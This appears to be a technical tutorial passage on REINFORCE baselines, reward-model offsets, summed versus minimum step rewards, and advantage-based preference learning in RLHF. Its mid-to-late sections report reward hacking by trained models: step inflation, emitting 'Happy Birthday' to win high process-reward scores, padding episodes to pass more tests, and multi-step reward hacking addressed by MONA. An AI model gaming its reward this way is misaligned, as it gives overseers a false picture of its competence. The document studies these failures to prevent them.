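The average immediate reward in S is 0.5 for the untrained policy. With this as the baseline, bait has weight +0.5 and score −0.5, and walk has weight −0.5 and score +0.5. Weight times score is −0.25 for both, so every episode moves θ_S by the same amount in the wrong direction. The variance is zero, and the agent learns to take the bait more reliably than before. Subtracting V(S) = 1.175 instead changes the products to +0.0875 for bait and −0.5875 for walk, but their mean is still −0.25.

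In CartPole with a constant reward of 1, subtracting the mean reward gives every push a weight of zero. The myopic agent's parameters then stop drifting, but it still learns nothing.

The term γV(s_(t+1)) in the temporal-difference residual corrects the mean because it depends on the state the action led to, and so estimates the missing future reward. A baseline must be the same for all actions in a state, so it can't make up for a future reward that differs between them.

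### Equal variance, different policies

In the earlier table, b = 0 and b = 2.35 give the same mean and variance, but taking the bait makes the agent more likely to take it again with b = 0 and less likely with b = 2.35. Chung and colleagues showed that this difference can decide which policy an agent ends up with.

The experiment used a three-armed bandit, a task with one state and one-step episodes, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy initially chose the best action less than 1% of the time. Training used the natural policy gradient, which rescales the update so that the sampled action's parameter moves by the step size times (r − b)/π(a), where r is the reward, b is the baseline and π(a) is the action's probability. Each baseline had 15 runs. The variance is a parabola in b with its minimum at b*, so b* − 0.5 and b* + 0.5 give equal variance. With the lower baseline, the policy quickly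 settled on one action, which in some runs was the second-best. With the higher baseline, every run ended at the best action. With b* itself, some runs still failed to reach the best action. Using the value function as the baseline doesn't minimize variance, but it led to the best action, though sometimes slowly.

A low baseline makes most weights positive, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it does. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. They prove that in this bandit the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a suboptimal policy with positive probability, while any baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads to the best action with probability 1, despite a higher variance. With such a baseline, only the best action has a positive weight.

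The same pattern appeared in a task with many steps, a grid of four rooms with a discount factor of 0.99. The goals were worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, and the best was in the furthest room. With a baseline 1 below b*, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines gave higher returns, although the policies kept some randomness and did not fully converge to the best policy. The agents used exact action values, so noisy returns can't have caused the failures.

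*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) shows that the value function works well as a baseline because it changes how fast an action that the agent keeps repeating takes over. Lower variance can't be the reason, because under the natural policy gradient the variance grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic, with or without a value baseline.

Suppose a bandit has only positive rewards and the agent chooses the same poor action a t times in a row. Without a baseline, the action's parameter rises by at least a fixed amount each time, and the probability of choosing anything else falls exponentially in t, fast enough that there is a positive chance the agent never tries another action. With V as the baseline, the weight is r(a) − V. As the probability of choosing a approaches 1, V approaches r(a) and the weight approaches zero. The probability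 of choosing something else then falls no faster than about 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so the agent is guaranteed to try another action eventually.

From this, Mei and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the best one with probability 1, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Convergence can be slow. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, a policy that started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best action took about 8 million updates to move away from it. The proof also assumes that the agent knows the true state values, and Mei and colleagues leave the effect of estimating them open.

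Plain REINFORCE takes smaller steps than the natural gradient when the policy is nearly deterministic. Chung and colleagues prove that plain REINFORCE converges to the better action in a two-action bandit, but they found that with a negative baseline it can stay near the worse action for a long time. A toy RLHF agent can end up in this situation by accident because the labels don't determine the constant offset in the predicted rewards. If the reward model learns a large positive offset, the weights on the log-probability gradients all become positive, as they would with a very low baseline.

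## What errors in the reward model do to the return

An arbitrary offset in the predicted rewards can make every weight positive. When episodes differ in length, it can also change which action has the higher return. The immediate predicted reward contains only its own error, but the return also includes the errors of all later steps, and the agent can influence how many steps follow.

### The constant that comparisons leave open

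Suppose the reward model outputs r_t + c, with the same constant c at every step. Labels on equal-length segments can't determine c, and c has no effect on the expected myopic update. The immediate predicted reward is 1 + c for bait and c for walk, so the update for θ_S is still −0.25.

It does affect the return. With n steps remaining, the constant adds

c (1 − γ^n) / (1 − γ)

A positive c therefore pays the agent for every extra step, and a negative c charges it.

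If the reward model adds a constant c = −3 to every reward, the bait returns −2. Walking and then going forward has predicted rewards of −3 and 0, for a return of −3 from S, so the bait looks better. In general, the best path returns 2.7 + 1.9c and the bait returns 1 + c, so the order flips when c is below about −1.89. The untrained policy is more sensitive, because its slope for θ_S, 0.25 × (0.35 + 0.9c), turns negative once c falls below about −0.39. A large positive constant causes the opposite mistake. With c = 2, walking and then going back returns 3.8 and the bait returns 3, so walking and going back looks better even though its true reward is 0 and the bait's is 1.

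In CartPole, adding a constant of −2 to the built-in reward of 1 per step makes it −1. With γ = 0.99, the return is then −9.6 with 10 steps remaining and −63.4 with 100, so the agent learns to drop the pole as soon as it can. A labeller who follows the built-in reward can't prevent this by comparing clips taken before the fall, because any two such clips of equal length have the same total reward and the labeller has to choose between them at random.

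According to the documentation for imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, reward learning can solve CartPole by getting only the sign of the reward right. If the predicted rewards are positive, the agent learns to balance the pole whether or not the reward model has learned anything from the labels. Balancing the pole in ordinary CartPole is therefore weak evidence that a toy RLHF agent's reward model works.

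### Making all episodes the same length

In the two-step example, adding one blank step after the bait makes every episode two steps long. If the reward model also adds c = −3 to the blank step, the bait returns −2 + 0.9 × (−3) = −4.7. The best path still returns −3, so it is ahead again by the original margin of 1.7, because the constant now contributes 1.9c = −5.7 to both returns.

When every episode has T steps, c adds the same amount to the return at step t whatever the agent does. That amount acts as a baseline, so it doesn't change the expected update.

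Christiano and colleagues removed all variable-length episodes from their experiments, though for a different reason. A rule that ends the episode when a robot falls over reveals part of the task, and they wanted the agent to learn the task from human feedback alone. In the robot tasks, they replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and the ends of games from the agent, so it saw one continuous episode. When a simulated labeller gave the feedback, they also replaced the end of a game with a penalty in every game except Pong.

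By default, the imitation library raises an error when its version of the method is trained on a task with variable episode length. Users can turn this check off, for example when the condition that ends an episode is simple but the goal is complex. The documentation's example is a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube without falling over.

Making all CartPole episodes the same length means running the simulation to step 500 even after the pole has fallen. Every episode would then have a total built-in reward of 500, which makes that reward useless. The reward model has to learn from the labels that a fallen pole is bad, so some of the clips must show a fallen pole.

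The time limit can cause a smaller problem. The constant adds less to the return near the end of an episode, and a baseline that depends only on the pole and cart, not on the time, can't remove this difference exactly. In plain REINFORCE, this adds noise but no bias. If a critic's predictions also replace later rewards, the calculation should still include the critic's value for the state where the time limit cuts the episode off, because that state is not a true terminal state, as Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* explains.

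Another remedy uses the ending to determine c. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests adding endless steps after termination and fixing their reward at 0. Comparisons that include these steps now depend on c. In the two-step example, walk and forward total 3 + 2c, while bait and a blank step total 1 + c, a difference of 2 + c. If c = −3, the model predicts that the labeller chooses the better path with probability 0.27, but the true probability is 0.88, so training pushes c towards 0.

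The remedy needs clips in which an episode ends early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) removed such clips from a dataset of human preferences and found that agents did much worse under the usual assumption that people compare summed rewards.

### Normalising the predicted rewards

Christiano and colleagues also shifted the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and scaled them to a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. They trained several reward models, usually three, and normalised each model's outputs before averaging them, which keeps a model with unusually large outputs from dominating.

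Subtracting the mean reward leaves the expected update unchanged when all episodes have the same length, but otherwise it amounts to choosing another value of c. The untrained policy in the two-step example collects 1.25 per episode over an average of 1.5 steps, so the mean reward per step is 0.83. Subtracting it changes the slope for θ_S from +0.0875 to −0.1, and the agent starts to move towards the bait. The agent can recover as it learns to go forward, because after the subtraction the best path still returns 1.12 and the bait only 0.17. In ordinary CartPole, the built-in reward is 1 at every step, so subtracting the mean makes every reward 0 and leaves no learning signal.

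Scaling is safer, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number k doesn't change which policy is best. It multiplies the gradient by k and its variance by k², which affects the update in the same way as making the step size k times as large. The agent still needs about 75 episodes before the noise falls to the size of the slope for θ_S, but each noisy step is longer. With k = 10 and α = 0.1, a single episode of walk and forward raises p from 0.5 to 0.79 instead of 0.534.

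The labels determine the scale of the predicted rewards only if they are sometimes inconsistent. If a simulated labeller always chooses the segment with more reward, larger predictions always fit better. For two segments whose total predicted rewards differ by 2, tripling every reward cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.002. Without regularisation, the predicted rewards keep growing during training, and the policy's effective step size grows with them.

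Normalising each batch by its own values can let one extreme episode rescale the rewards of all the others. For this reason, *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, recommends dividing rewards by a fixed number instead of each batch's maximum.

### Small errors in long episodes

A steady error of 0.1 per step adds 0.1/(1 − γ) to the return in a long episode. This is 1 at γ = 0.9, 10 at γ = 0.99 and 20 at γ = 0.995. The immediate predicted reward is off by 0.1 in all three cases.

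Random errors grow more slowly because they partly cancel. If the errors at each step were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1, they would add an error with a standard deviation of about 0.7 to the return at γ = 0.99. But a reward model gives the same output every time it scores the same state and action, so running more episodes doesn't average out its errors.

If the error is the same everywhere, it is just another constant c, and equal episode lengths remove its effect. But the agent can exploit an error that occurs only in some states, especially if it can return to them. Suppose state M had a third action, "wait", which leaves the agent in M and has a true reward of 0, but the reward model mistakenly predicts 0.4 for it. The myopic update would still favour forward, since 3 is more than 0.4. With returns at γ = 0.9, however, waiting forever is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4, and even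 one wait before going forward raises the return from 3 to 3.1. Any error above 0.3 makes waiting worthwhile, and at γ = 0.99 an error above 0.03 is enough. Equal episode lengths don't help, because the blank steps after forward don't contain the error.

The long volleys in Pong are probably the best-known case of an RLHF agent prolonging play, but Christiano and colleagues did not show that the agent was accumulating small errors in the predicted reward. If the reward model penalized lost points and gave no reward for points won, an endless volley would be optimal even with no error on the steps in between.

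*ScalePRM* (2025) describes a clearer case of padding, in a language model whose reward depended 40% on the average correctness of its reasoning steps and 60% on the final verdict. The model learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. Its reward kept rising, but this reward design produced the worst accuracy of all those tested. The researchers call this step inflation. It shows that averaging step scores instead of summing them doesn't necessarily stop an agent from padding an episode with easy steps.

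This can happen even when the rewards are accurate or aren't learned at all. *T1* rewards an agent for each software test it passes and warns that this can encourage the agent to keep going just to pass more tests, so it monitors the number of turns per episode.

### A reward model that changes during training

In RLHF, the reward model keeps training on new labels, so the same episode can have a different return a few minutes later. Christiano and colleagues said this was why they used policy gradient methods, which had already worked on problems with changing rewards.

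Plain REINFORCE is fairly safe from outdated rewards because it uses each episode for one update and then discards it. If the program keeps old episodes, it should store the states and actions and recompute the rewards with the current reward model. Reusing stored returns would mix predictions from an earlier version of the model with those from the current one.

A learned baseline also becomes outdated when the reward model changes. Suppose the agent in the equal-length version of the two-step example has learned V(S) = 1.175, and the reward model's constant then drifts from 0 to −3. Every return from S falls by 5.7. The old baseline adds no bias, but it adds 0.25 × 5.7² = 8.1 to a variance of 0.228, by the variance formula in the previous section. Normalising the rewards after each round of reward learning prevents this jump. A critic that replaces later rewards with its own predictions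 can also bias the update until those predictions match the new rewards.

The policy may also have become too deterministic to adapt to a corrected reward model. If the agent walks in only 1% of episodes, it will rarely receive the higher reward that the corrected model gives for walking. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues adjusted a bonus for random behaviour on the robot tasks. On the Atari games, they trained the reward model for 200 passes before the policy started learning, to make it less likely that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy from an untrained model. They also kept only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels had enough influence.

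Freezing the reward model would avoid all this, but it hurt the Pong agent because the early labels didn't cover the situations the agent reached later. A toy implementation can compromise by alternating between reward learning and policy training, as the small public implementation does. The reward model then changes only between rounds, when the program can reset its baseline.

### Replacing the sum with a minimum

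*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes many failures of learned rewards in mathematical reasoning to summing rewards. In its setup, a language model writes a solution in steps, and a process reward model scores each step. The usual return for a step is the sum of the scores from that step onward. The paper instead uses the lowest score in the solution as the return for every step up to and including the one with that score, and 0 for every later step.

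Suppose a wrong solution has two steps of sensible planning followed by an error and a weak conclusion. With γ = 1 and no baseline, the two methods give these returns:

| Step | Score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| planning | +0.8 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| more planning | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| first error | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| conclusion | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Summing the scores makes planning more likely and solving less likely. Cheng and colleagues show the same pattern in a real solution from training, and report that a model trained on the sum learned to discuss problems without solving them. Taking the minimum also keeps the return within the range of a single score, so small errors can't accumulate.

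The implementation leaves the code for returns alone and changes the rewards that go into it. Each score r_i becomes

r_i* = r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

where T is a temperature, set to 0.1. Low scores get nearly all the weight. In the example, the error's score becomes −0.49 and the others become almost 0, so the ordinary sum of the new rewards is close to the minimum.

Giving a return of zero to steps after the lowest-scoring one makes the update depend on the additive constant that comparisons don't determine. Suppose an early step scores 0.2 and the last step could score 0.9 or 0.1. The better last step gets a return of 0 and the worse one gets 0.1, so the update favours the worse one. This doesn't happen when wrong steps have negative scores. Cheng and colleagues trained their reward model on human labels of correct and incorrect steps, so a score of zero has a meaning that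 it lacks in a model trained only on comparisons.

The experiments used three Qwen models, trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions per problem and a leave-one-out baseline. When the return was the sum of the predicted rewards, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25. By step 80 its average score on five benchmarks was around 30, below its starting score of 39.5. When the return was the minimum of the predicted rewards, the model reached 49.3, compared with 48.3 for a reward that only checks the final answer. Combining the minimum with checked answers on a tenth of the problems gave 53.3.

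The combined method's average of 53.3 depends heavily on one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and the other two methods scored 60. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, all three methods are within 0.7 points of each other. The combined method also had the highest average on the other two models, though by smaller margins. All the scores come from each run's best saved checkpoint, so they don't show what happened later in training. With the minimum alone, the reward kept rising after step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

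By then the model was exploiting the reward model in a different way. It wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, which the reward model scored highly. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model scores each step without information about whether another step follows. Using the minimum of the step scores also encourages short solutions, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it, whereas a sum of positive scores encourages long ones.

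Another of their failures shows the effect of a per-step constant in practice. They subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions from each step's reward before computing the return. Like a negative c, this penalized solutions with more steps more heavily. The model learned to avoid the blank lines that separate steps and wrote each solution as a single long step.

### Later tests of the minimum

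*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) reused the code of *Stop Summation* with its own reward models. With a reward model trained on human labels, using the minimum did not prevent the training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from collapsing in fewer than 50 iterations. The same policy finished training with no sign of exploitation when the reward model had the same design but had learned from a language model's own probabilities instead of human labels. Both runs used the minimum, so the difference came from the reward model. When the policy was a general-purpose model of the same size, it eventually exploited both reward models.

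*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compared the minimum with the mean on medical questions, with all other settings the same. With the minimum, average accuracy rose 8.5 points above the untrained model's. With the mean, accuracy eventually fell 0.9 points below the untrained model's, even as the predicted reward approached its maximum of 1. This supports the idea that good steps shouldn't make up for bad ones. The comparison doesn't test the sum, whose size also depends on the number of steps.

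Summing future step scores can work if the sums are used only on some problems. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) use the sums only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong. They normalize the sums by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. When at least one answer is correct, they use the checked answers instead. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this beat the same method without the sum over future steps on five of six benchmarks and tied on the sixth. When they used the step scores on every problem, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 41.6% to 34.0%, below the 39.8% from checked answers alone. They did not compare the sum with the minimum in these tests.

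Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same number to all the summed rewards for a problem doesn't affect their method. The proof doesn't cover a constant added to every step's score, because in a ten-step solution the first step's summed reward would include the constant ten times and the last step's only once.

The evidence against the sum in *Stop Summation* therefore covers only one kind of reward model, used with little or no check on the final answer. Cheng and colleagues treat the minimum as the natural measure of a solution because it is used to choose among finished solutions, where the one whose lowest step score is highest wins. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) weakens that case, since it found that the mean works slightly better for this purpose.

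### Remedies that change the objective

Using the minimum reward as the return would be a mistake in the two-step example. Walk and forward have rewards of 0 and 3, so their minimum is 0, while the bait's is 1. The expected update for θ_S is −0.25, the same as the myopic update, and the update for θ_M is zero because "forward" comes after the worst step. The agent would learn to take the bait and wouldn't learn what to do in M. A minimum suits a proof, because one false step can invalidate it, but not a task where the agent has to accept a low reward now to get a high one later.

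Lowering γ also limits how much the errors accumulate, but it discounts the true rewards too. When γ is below 0.33, the bait becomes the best choice.

The best policy under the current reward model stays the same after scaling all rewards by a positive number, recomputing old rewards or updating the baseline. Subtracting a constant also leaves it unchanged, provided that all episodes have the same length. Making the lengths equal preserves the original objective only if the added steps have a true reward of 0. If a penalty replaces the ending, as on the robots, the size of the penalty becomes part of the objective. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* advises researchers who force a fixed length in other ways to explain how this biases the set of optimal policies.

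None of these adjustments corrects a reward model that overvalues one action, such as waiting in M. Correcting it requires new labels on the episodes in which the agent exploits the error, or a trusted reward such as a checked answer. Both fixes change the predicted rewards but not how the return is calculated from them.

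## When the immediate signal is the right one

The case for returns assumes that the model predicts a reward, which covers only one step. But people labeling clips may instead judge how good each decision was, in which case the model learns an advantage. An advantage already includes an action's later consequences, so the policy update can use it without adding up later steps.

### Judging decisions

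*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people compare clips by regret. The regret of an action is the expected return the agent gives up by taking it instead of the best action. With a star for values under the best possible policy, it is

regret(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a) = −A*(s,a)

A clip's regret is the sum over its steps, and the labeller tends to choose the clip with less of it:

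P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

This is the earlier Bradley-Terry formula with the optimal advantage A* in place of the reward. The loss and the code are the same, so a program that fits a "reward model" to such labels will learn advantages instead, and nobody could tell from its output.

In the two-step example, the best policy is to walk and then go forward, so V*(S) = 2.7 and V*(M) = 3. The optimal advantages are 1 − 2.7 = −1.7 for bait, 0 for walk, 0 for forward and −3 for back. A labeller who compares single steps by reward prefers bait to walk with probability 0.73, while one who compares them by regret prefers walk to bait with probability σ(1.7), or about 0.85.

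This disagreement disappears when the labeller compares whole episodes. Without discounting, the regret of bait is 2 and the regret of walk and forward is 0, so the labeller prefers the longer path with probability σ(2) = 0.88, the same as under summed rewards. The two models always agree when the environment is deterministic and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. They disagree on short clips, the kind people usually label in RLHF.

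The argument for regret rests partly on examples. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, and two clips each show two steps. In one clip both moves are optimal, and in the other both are wrong. The rewards sum to −2 in each, so a labeller who adds up rewards has to choose at random. The regrets are 0 and 4, and a labeller who uses regret picks the better clip 98% of the time. In another example, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while a second car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second clip contains a penalty, yet most people would surely prefer it.

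CartPole has the same problem, because its constant reward doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. In the earlier example, a left push had a return of 9.6 and a right push had a return of 63.4. If the right push is the best the agent can do from that state, the optimal advantages are −53.8 for left and 0 for right. A myopic update using these advantages is about 13.5 towards right, the same as the update using returns.

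In theory, unlimited labels from a labeller who follows the regret model are also enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The paper proves that labels based on summed rewards don't guarantee this in three situations: when the labels contain no noise, when episodes from the same state can differ in length, and when clips are one step long. The two-step example shows the problem with one-step clips. If a labeller reports only that bait gives more reward than walk, we can't tell whether walking is worth it.

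The researchers tested the idea by collecting people's preferences in a grid world. The regret model predicted their choices better than summed rewards did, and the reward functions learned with it produced policies that matched people's interests better. Because the grid was deterministic, the experiment didn't test the model's assumption that people prefer a sound decision to a lucky outcome. Under that assumption, people would mark down the decision to buy a lottery ticket even if the ticket won. The researchers suspect that people can judge by either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and the interface. The model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely in a task they don't know well.

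The evidence makes regret a serious alternative, but it doesn't establish that every labeller uses it. The same person may well judge some clips by what happened and others by what was about to happen.

### Why the myopic update now works

With optimal advantages as the signal, the expected myopic update for θ_S is

p(1 − p) × (0 − (−1.7)) = 0.25 × 1.7 = +0.425

The agent learns to walk. The same update on the true rewards was −0.25.

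*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* proves the general version. If the highest signal available in every state is 0, the policies that maximize the sum of the signal are exactly those that pick an action with the highest immediate signal in every state. No action has a positive signal, so no sequence of actions can add up to more than 0. The agent can get exactly 0 by choosing a best action at each step. If it ever takes an action with a negative signal, the sum falls below 0 and no later action can raise it.

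Optimal advantages satisfy the condition by definition, since the best action in a state has an advantage of 0. The discount factor then doesn't affect which policy is best, so γ = 0 works as well as any other value. The agent doesn't need reinforcement learning, because with two actions per state, a program can look up both signals and take the action with the higher one. According to the paper, running a learning algorithm on top of a correct advantage function wastes computation and experience.

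If one runs REINFORCE anyway, the myopic version learns quickly. With exact updates and a step size of 0.1, the two-step agent's expected return rises from 1.18 to about 1.84 after 30 updates and 2.44 after 100. Training with returns on the true rewards reached 1.61 and 2.34 at the same points. The comparison is a little unfair to training with returns, because whoever supplied the advantages for the myopic version had already worked out the best policy.

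A programmer who doesn't know that the signal is an advantage will probably add it up into returns. One might expect this to count the future twice. In the untrained example, bait has a return of −1.7. Walk has a signal of 0 and is followed by forward (0) or back (−3) with equal probability, so its expected return is 0.9 × (−1.5) = −1.35. The update for θ_S is therefore

0.25 × (−1.35 + 1.7) = +0.0875

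This is the same slope that the true rewards gave.

The reason is reward shaping, which Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add its discounted change to each reward:

r'_t = r_t + γ Φ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)

In a return, the potentials of all later states cancel, as the state values did in generalized advantage estimation at λ = 1. If Φ is 0 after the episode ends, what remains is

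G'_t = G_t − Φ(s_t)

The potential of the current state is a baseline. If Φ = V*, the shaped reward in a deterministic environment is r_t + γ V*(s_(t+1)) − V*(s_t), which is the optimal advantage. In a random environment, it equals the advantage on average. Adding up optimal advantages is therefore REINFORCE with V* as the baseline, provided that the advantages and the return use the same γ. In the three episodes, the return minus the baseline is 1 − 2.7 = −1.7 for bait, 2.7 − 2.7 = 0 for walk and forward, and 0 − 2.7 = −2.7 for walk and back.

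V* isn't a very good baseline for an untrained policy, whose own value in S is only 1.175. By the variance formula given earlier, the variance for θ_S is 0.228 + 0.25 × (2.7 − 1.175)² = 0.81, higher than the 0.57 with no baseline. The agent would need about 106 episodes before the noise fell to the size of the slope. With the myopic update on the same advantages, it would need only one episode, because the update's mean is larger and the later choice in M doesn't affect it.

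### Errors in a learned advantage

A model fitted to a finite number of labels won't output exact advantages, so the highest signal in a state may be above or below 0. An error that is the same for every action in a state doesn't change the myopic update, but it can change the return a lot.

In the version of the example where M has a third action, "wait", with a reward of 0, waiting delays the reward of 3 by one step, so its optimal advantage is 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3. Suppose all the model's outputs are too high by 0.5, a constant that labels on equal-length clips can't determine. The signal is then 0.5 for forward, 0.2 for wait and −2.5 for back. The myopic agent still goes forward. With returns at γ = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, so the agent never leaves M. With true rewards, by contrast, the return was the safe choice.

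*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* studied this problem in 90 small grid worlds. A simulated labeller who followed the regret model supplied 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences over clips of one or two steps, with or without noise, for 1,080 runs in total. For each run, the paper compared two policies built from the same learned function: one that took the action with the highest immediate output, and one that treated the outputs as rewards and maximized their undiscounted sum.

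The researchers used the loops in the grid, which are paths that start and end in the same state, to predict any difference between the two. If the model's outputs around some loop add up to a positive number, an agent that maximizes the sum will go round it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will head for an exit, even in a task where it should keep going. Waiting in M is a one-step loop with a positive output of 0.2.

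The two policies performed the same in 1,005 of the 1,080 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the difference was in the predicted direction, and in the last two both policies were close to optimal. So confusing an advantage with a reward usually did no harm in these grids, and when it mattered, the cause was nearly always a false incentive to stop or to continue. All the labels came from the regret model, so the study can't show how often real labels produce such loops. The researchers also didn't find out what determines whether the best loop is positive or negative.

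Subtracting the highest output in each state from all the outputs there removes the problem. The maximum is then 0 everywhere, so the theorem applies, and in the 90 grids the two policies no longer differed. The researchers nevertheless advise against it, because the labels might have reflected rewards after all. In the two-step example, shifting the true rewards this way gives 0 for bait, −1 for walk, 0 for forward and −3 for back. The best path now returns −1 and the bait returns 0, so an agent that uses returns would choose the bait, as a myopic agent does.

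The preferred method is to include steps after the end of an episode in the comparisons, with their reward fixed at 0, as the previous section described. In 30 grid worlds, this moved the highest outputs closer to 0 without forcing them to equal 0. The programmer also doesn't have to decide which kind of labeller supplied the data.

They also found that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates action values directly, learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true rewards. The advantage at each step already includes information about distant rewards, so the algorithm can use that information sooner. Plain REINFORCE computes the whole return before updating anyway, so the shaping only acts as a good or bad baseline.

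### Feedback on single actions

In some methods, people give feedback on single actions. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, trains a model to predict a person's rating of each action, and the agent picks the action with the highest predicted rating. TAMER treats the rating as a judgement about the long run, so it doesn't need a return. COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans) uses a person's feedback to update a policy directly.

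Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) explain in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH came out of an observation about trainers. People praise an action that improves on what the agent has been doing lately and criticise one that is worse. The same action can earn praise when the agent is a beginner and indifference later on. This feedback is closer to the advantage over the current policy, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), than to a fixed reward. Shah and colleagues also cite behavioural evidence that trainers don't typically give one-step rewards.

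The myopic update is exactly right for this kind of signal, because the advantage is the action value minus a baseline. The untrained agent's advantages are +0.175 for walk and −0.175 for bait, a difference of 0.35, so the myopic update is 0.25 × 0.35 = +0.0875, which equals the true slope.

Shah and colleagues prove that summing these advantages into returns also gives the right update on average. Every later advantage has a mean of zero under the current policy, so the later terms add only noise. In M, for example, the agent picks forward and back equally often, and their advantages are +1.5 and −1.5.

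They consider a third form of feedback, in which the trainer has a target policy in mind and gives 1 to actions that agree with it and 0 to those that don't. The table compares the possible signals for the untrained two-step agent at γ = 0.9, with "walk" and "forward" as the trainer's target.

| Signal | bait | walk | back | forward | Myopic update for θ_S | Update for θ_S with returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
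| reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −0.25 | +0.0875 |
| agreement with a target policy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.3625 |
| advantage over the current policy | −0.175 | +0.175 | −1.5 | +1.5 | +0.0875 | +0.0875 |
| optimal advantage | −1.7 | 0 | −3 | 0 | +0.425 | +0.0875 |

The myopic update fails here only when the signal is the reward. The return works for all four signals, though for the agreement signal this depends on the task. Shah and colleagues prove that maximizing the discounted sum of agreement leads to the target policy, but their proof assumes that the feedback never stops. If the right action ends the episode, it gives a return of 1. A wrong action followed by two right ones gives 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so an agent trained on returns would learn to make the mistake.

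COACH itself lies between the myopic update and the full return. Like the GPOMDP algorithm described earlier, it keeps a decaying sum of score functions, called an eligibility trace, and multiplies it by each new piece of feedback:

e_t = λ e_(t−1) + ∇ log π(a_t|s_t)

θ ← θ + α f_t e_t

Here f_t is the feedback at step t, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Each action's total weight is the return computed from the feedback, discounted by λ, so λ = 0 gives the myopic update.

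Shah and colleagues object that COACH does not account for the discount factor that defines the task. In the two-step example with γ = 0.3, taking the bait is correct, but COACH with λ = 1 and reward feedback would assign walking a value of up to 3 and learn to walk. Their variant, E-COACH, keeps λ at 1 and multiplies the feedback at step t by γ^t. They show that its expected update equals that of REINFORCE with the outer factor, so it should converge to a local optimum or a saddle point.

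An advantage over the current policy goes out of date when the policy improves, which is a problem for a program that stores labels. Suppose the agent goes forward in M only a fifth of the time when the labels are collected. Walking is then worth 0.54, less than the bait, so the correct advantages at that time are −0.23 for walk and +0.23 for bait. If the program freezes the model there and the agent then improves until it goes forward half the time, the myopic update still pushes it towards the bait, at −0.115.

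Returns computed from the same outdated labels give +0.0875, the correct slope for the improved agent. The old advantages are shaped rewards with the old policy's value as the potential, and any potential cancels when the rewards are summed. Summing them over the new agent's episodes therefore supplies the information that the labels lack. A system that relies on the myopic update needs fresh feedback throughout training, such as the feedback from COACH's live trainer.

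### Choosing myopia on purpose

Judging decisions is harder for people than judging results. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe the difference in terms of credit assignment, the problem of working out which past actions caused an outcome. A reinforcement learning algorithm solves this problem when the model learns a reward, but people who give value or advantage feedback have to solve it themselves, which requires them to know roughly how to do the task well.

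This limits how good the agent can become. Leike and colleagues expect that an agent which follows such guidance will typically not go far beyond human performance. It could miss moves like the Go program AlphaGo's move 37, which no human expert would have recommended and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. A simpler example is CartPole, where the agent has to push the cart right before moving it left. A labeller who doesn't know this will mark the push as a mistake. An agent that uses returns can discover that the label is wrong by trying the push, but a myopic agent can't.

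Training a policy from direct feedback can also require a labeller to respond to every action, which is impractical for algorithms that need weeks of play to learn an Atari game. A model that predicts the feedback reduces how much of it labellers must give, but doesn't supply knowledge they lack.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately accept the loss of surprising strategies because some of them are harmful. They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want, where no single step would be enough. An agent trained on returns learns such plans because the early steps get credit for the final reward they set up. Training each step only on its immediate reward removes that incentive.

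A purely myopic agent would be useless on many tasks, for the reasons given earlier. The method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", therefore adds a second term to the immediate reward. An overseer estimates how much each action improves the agent's future prospects, and the agent maximizes

r(s,a) + approval(s,a)

for the current step only. The foresight comes from the overseer's judgement and not from the rewards that the agent later collects.

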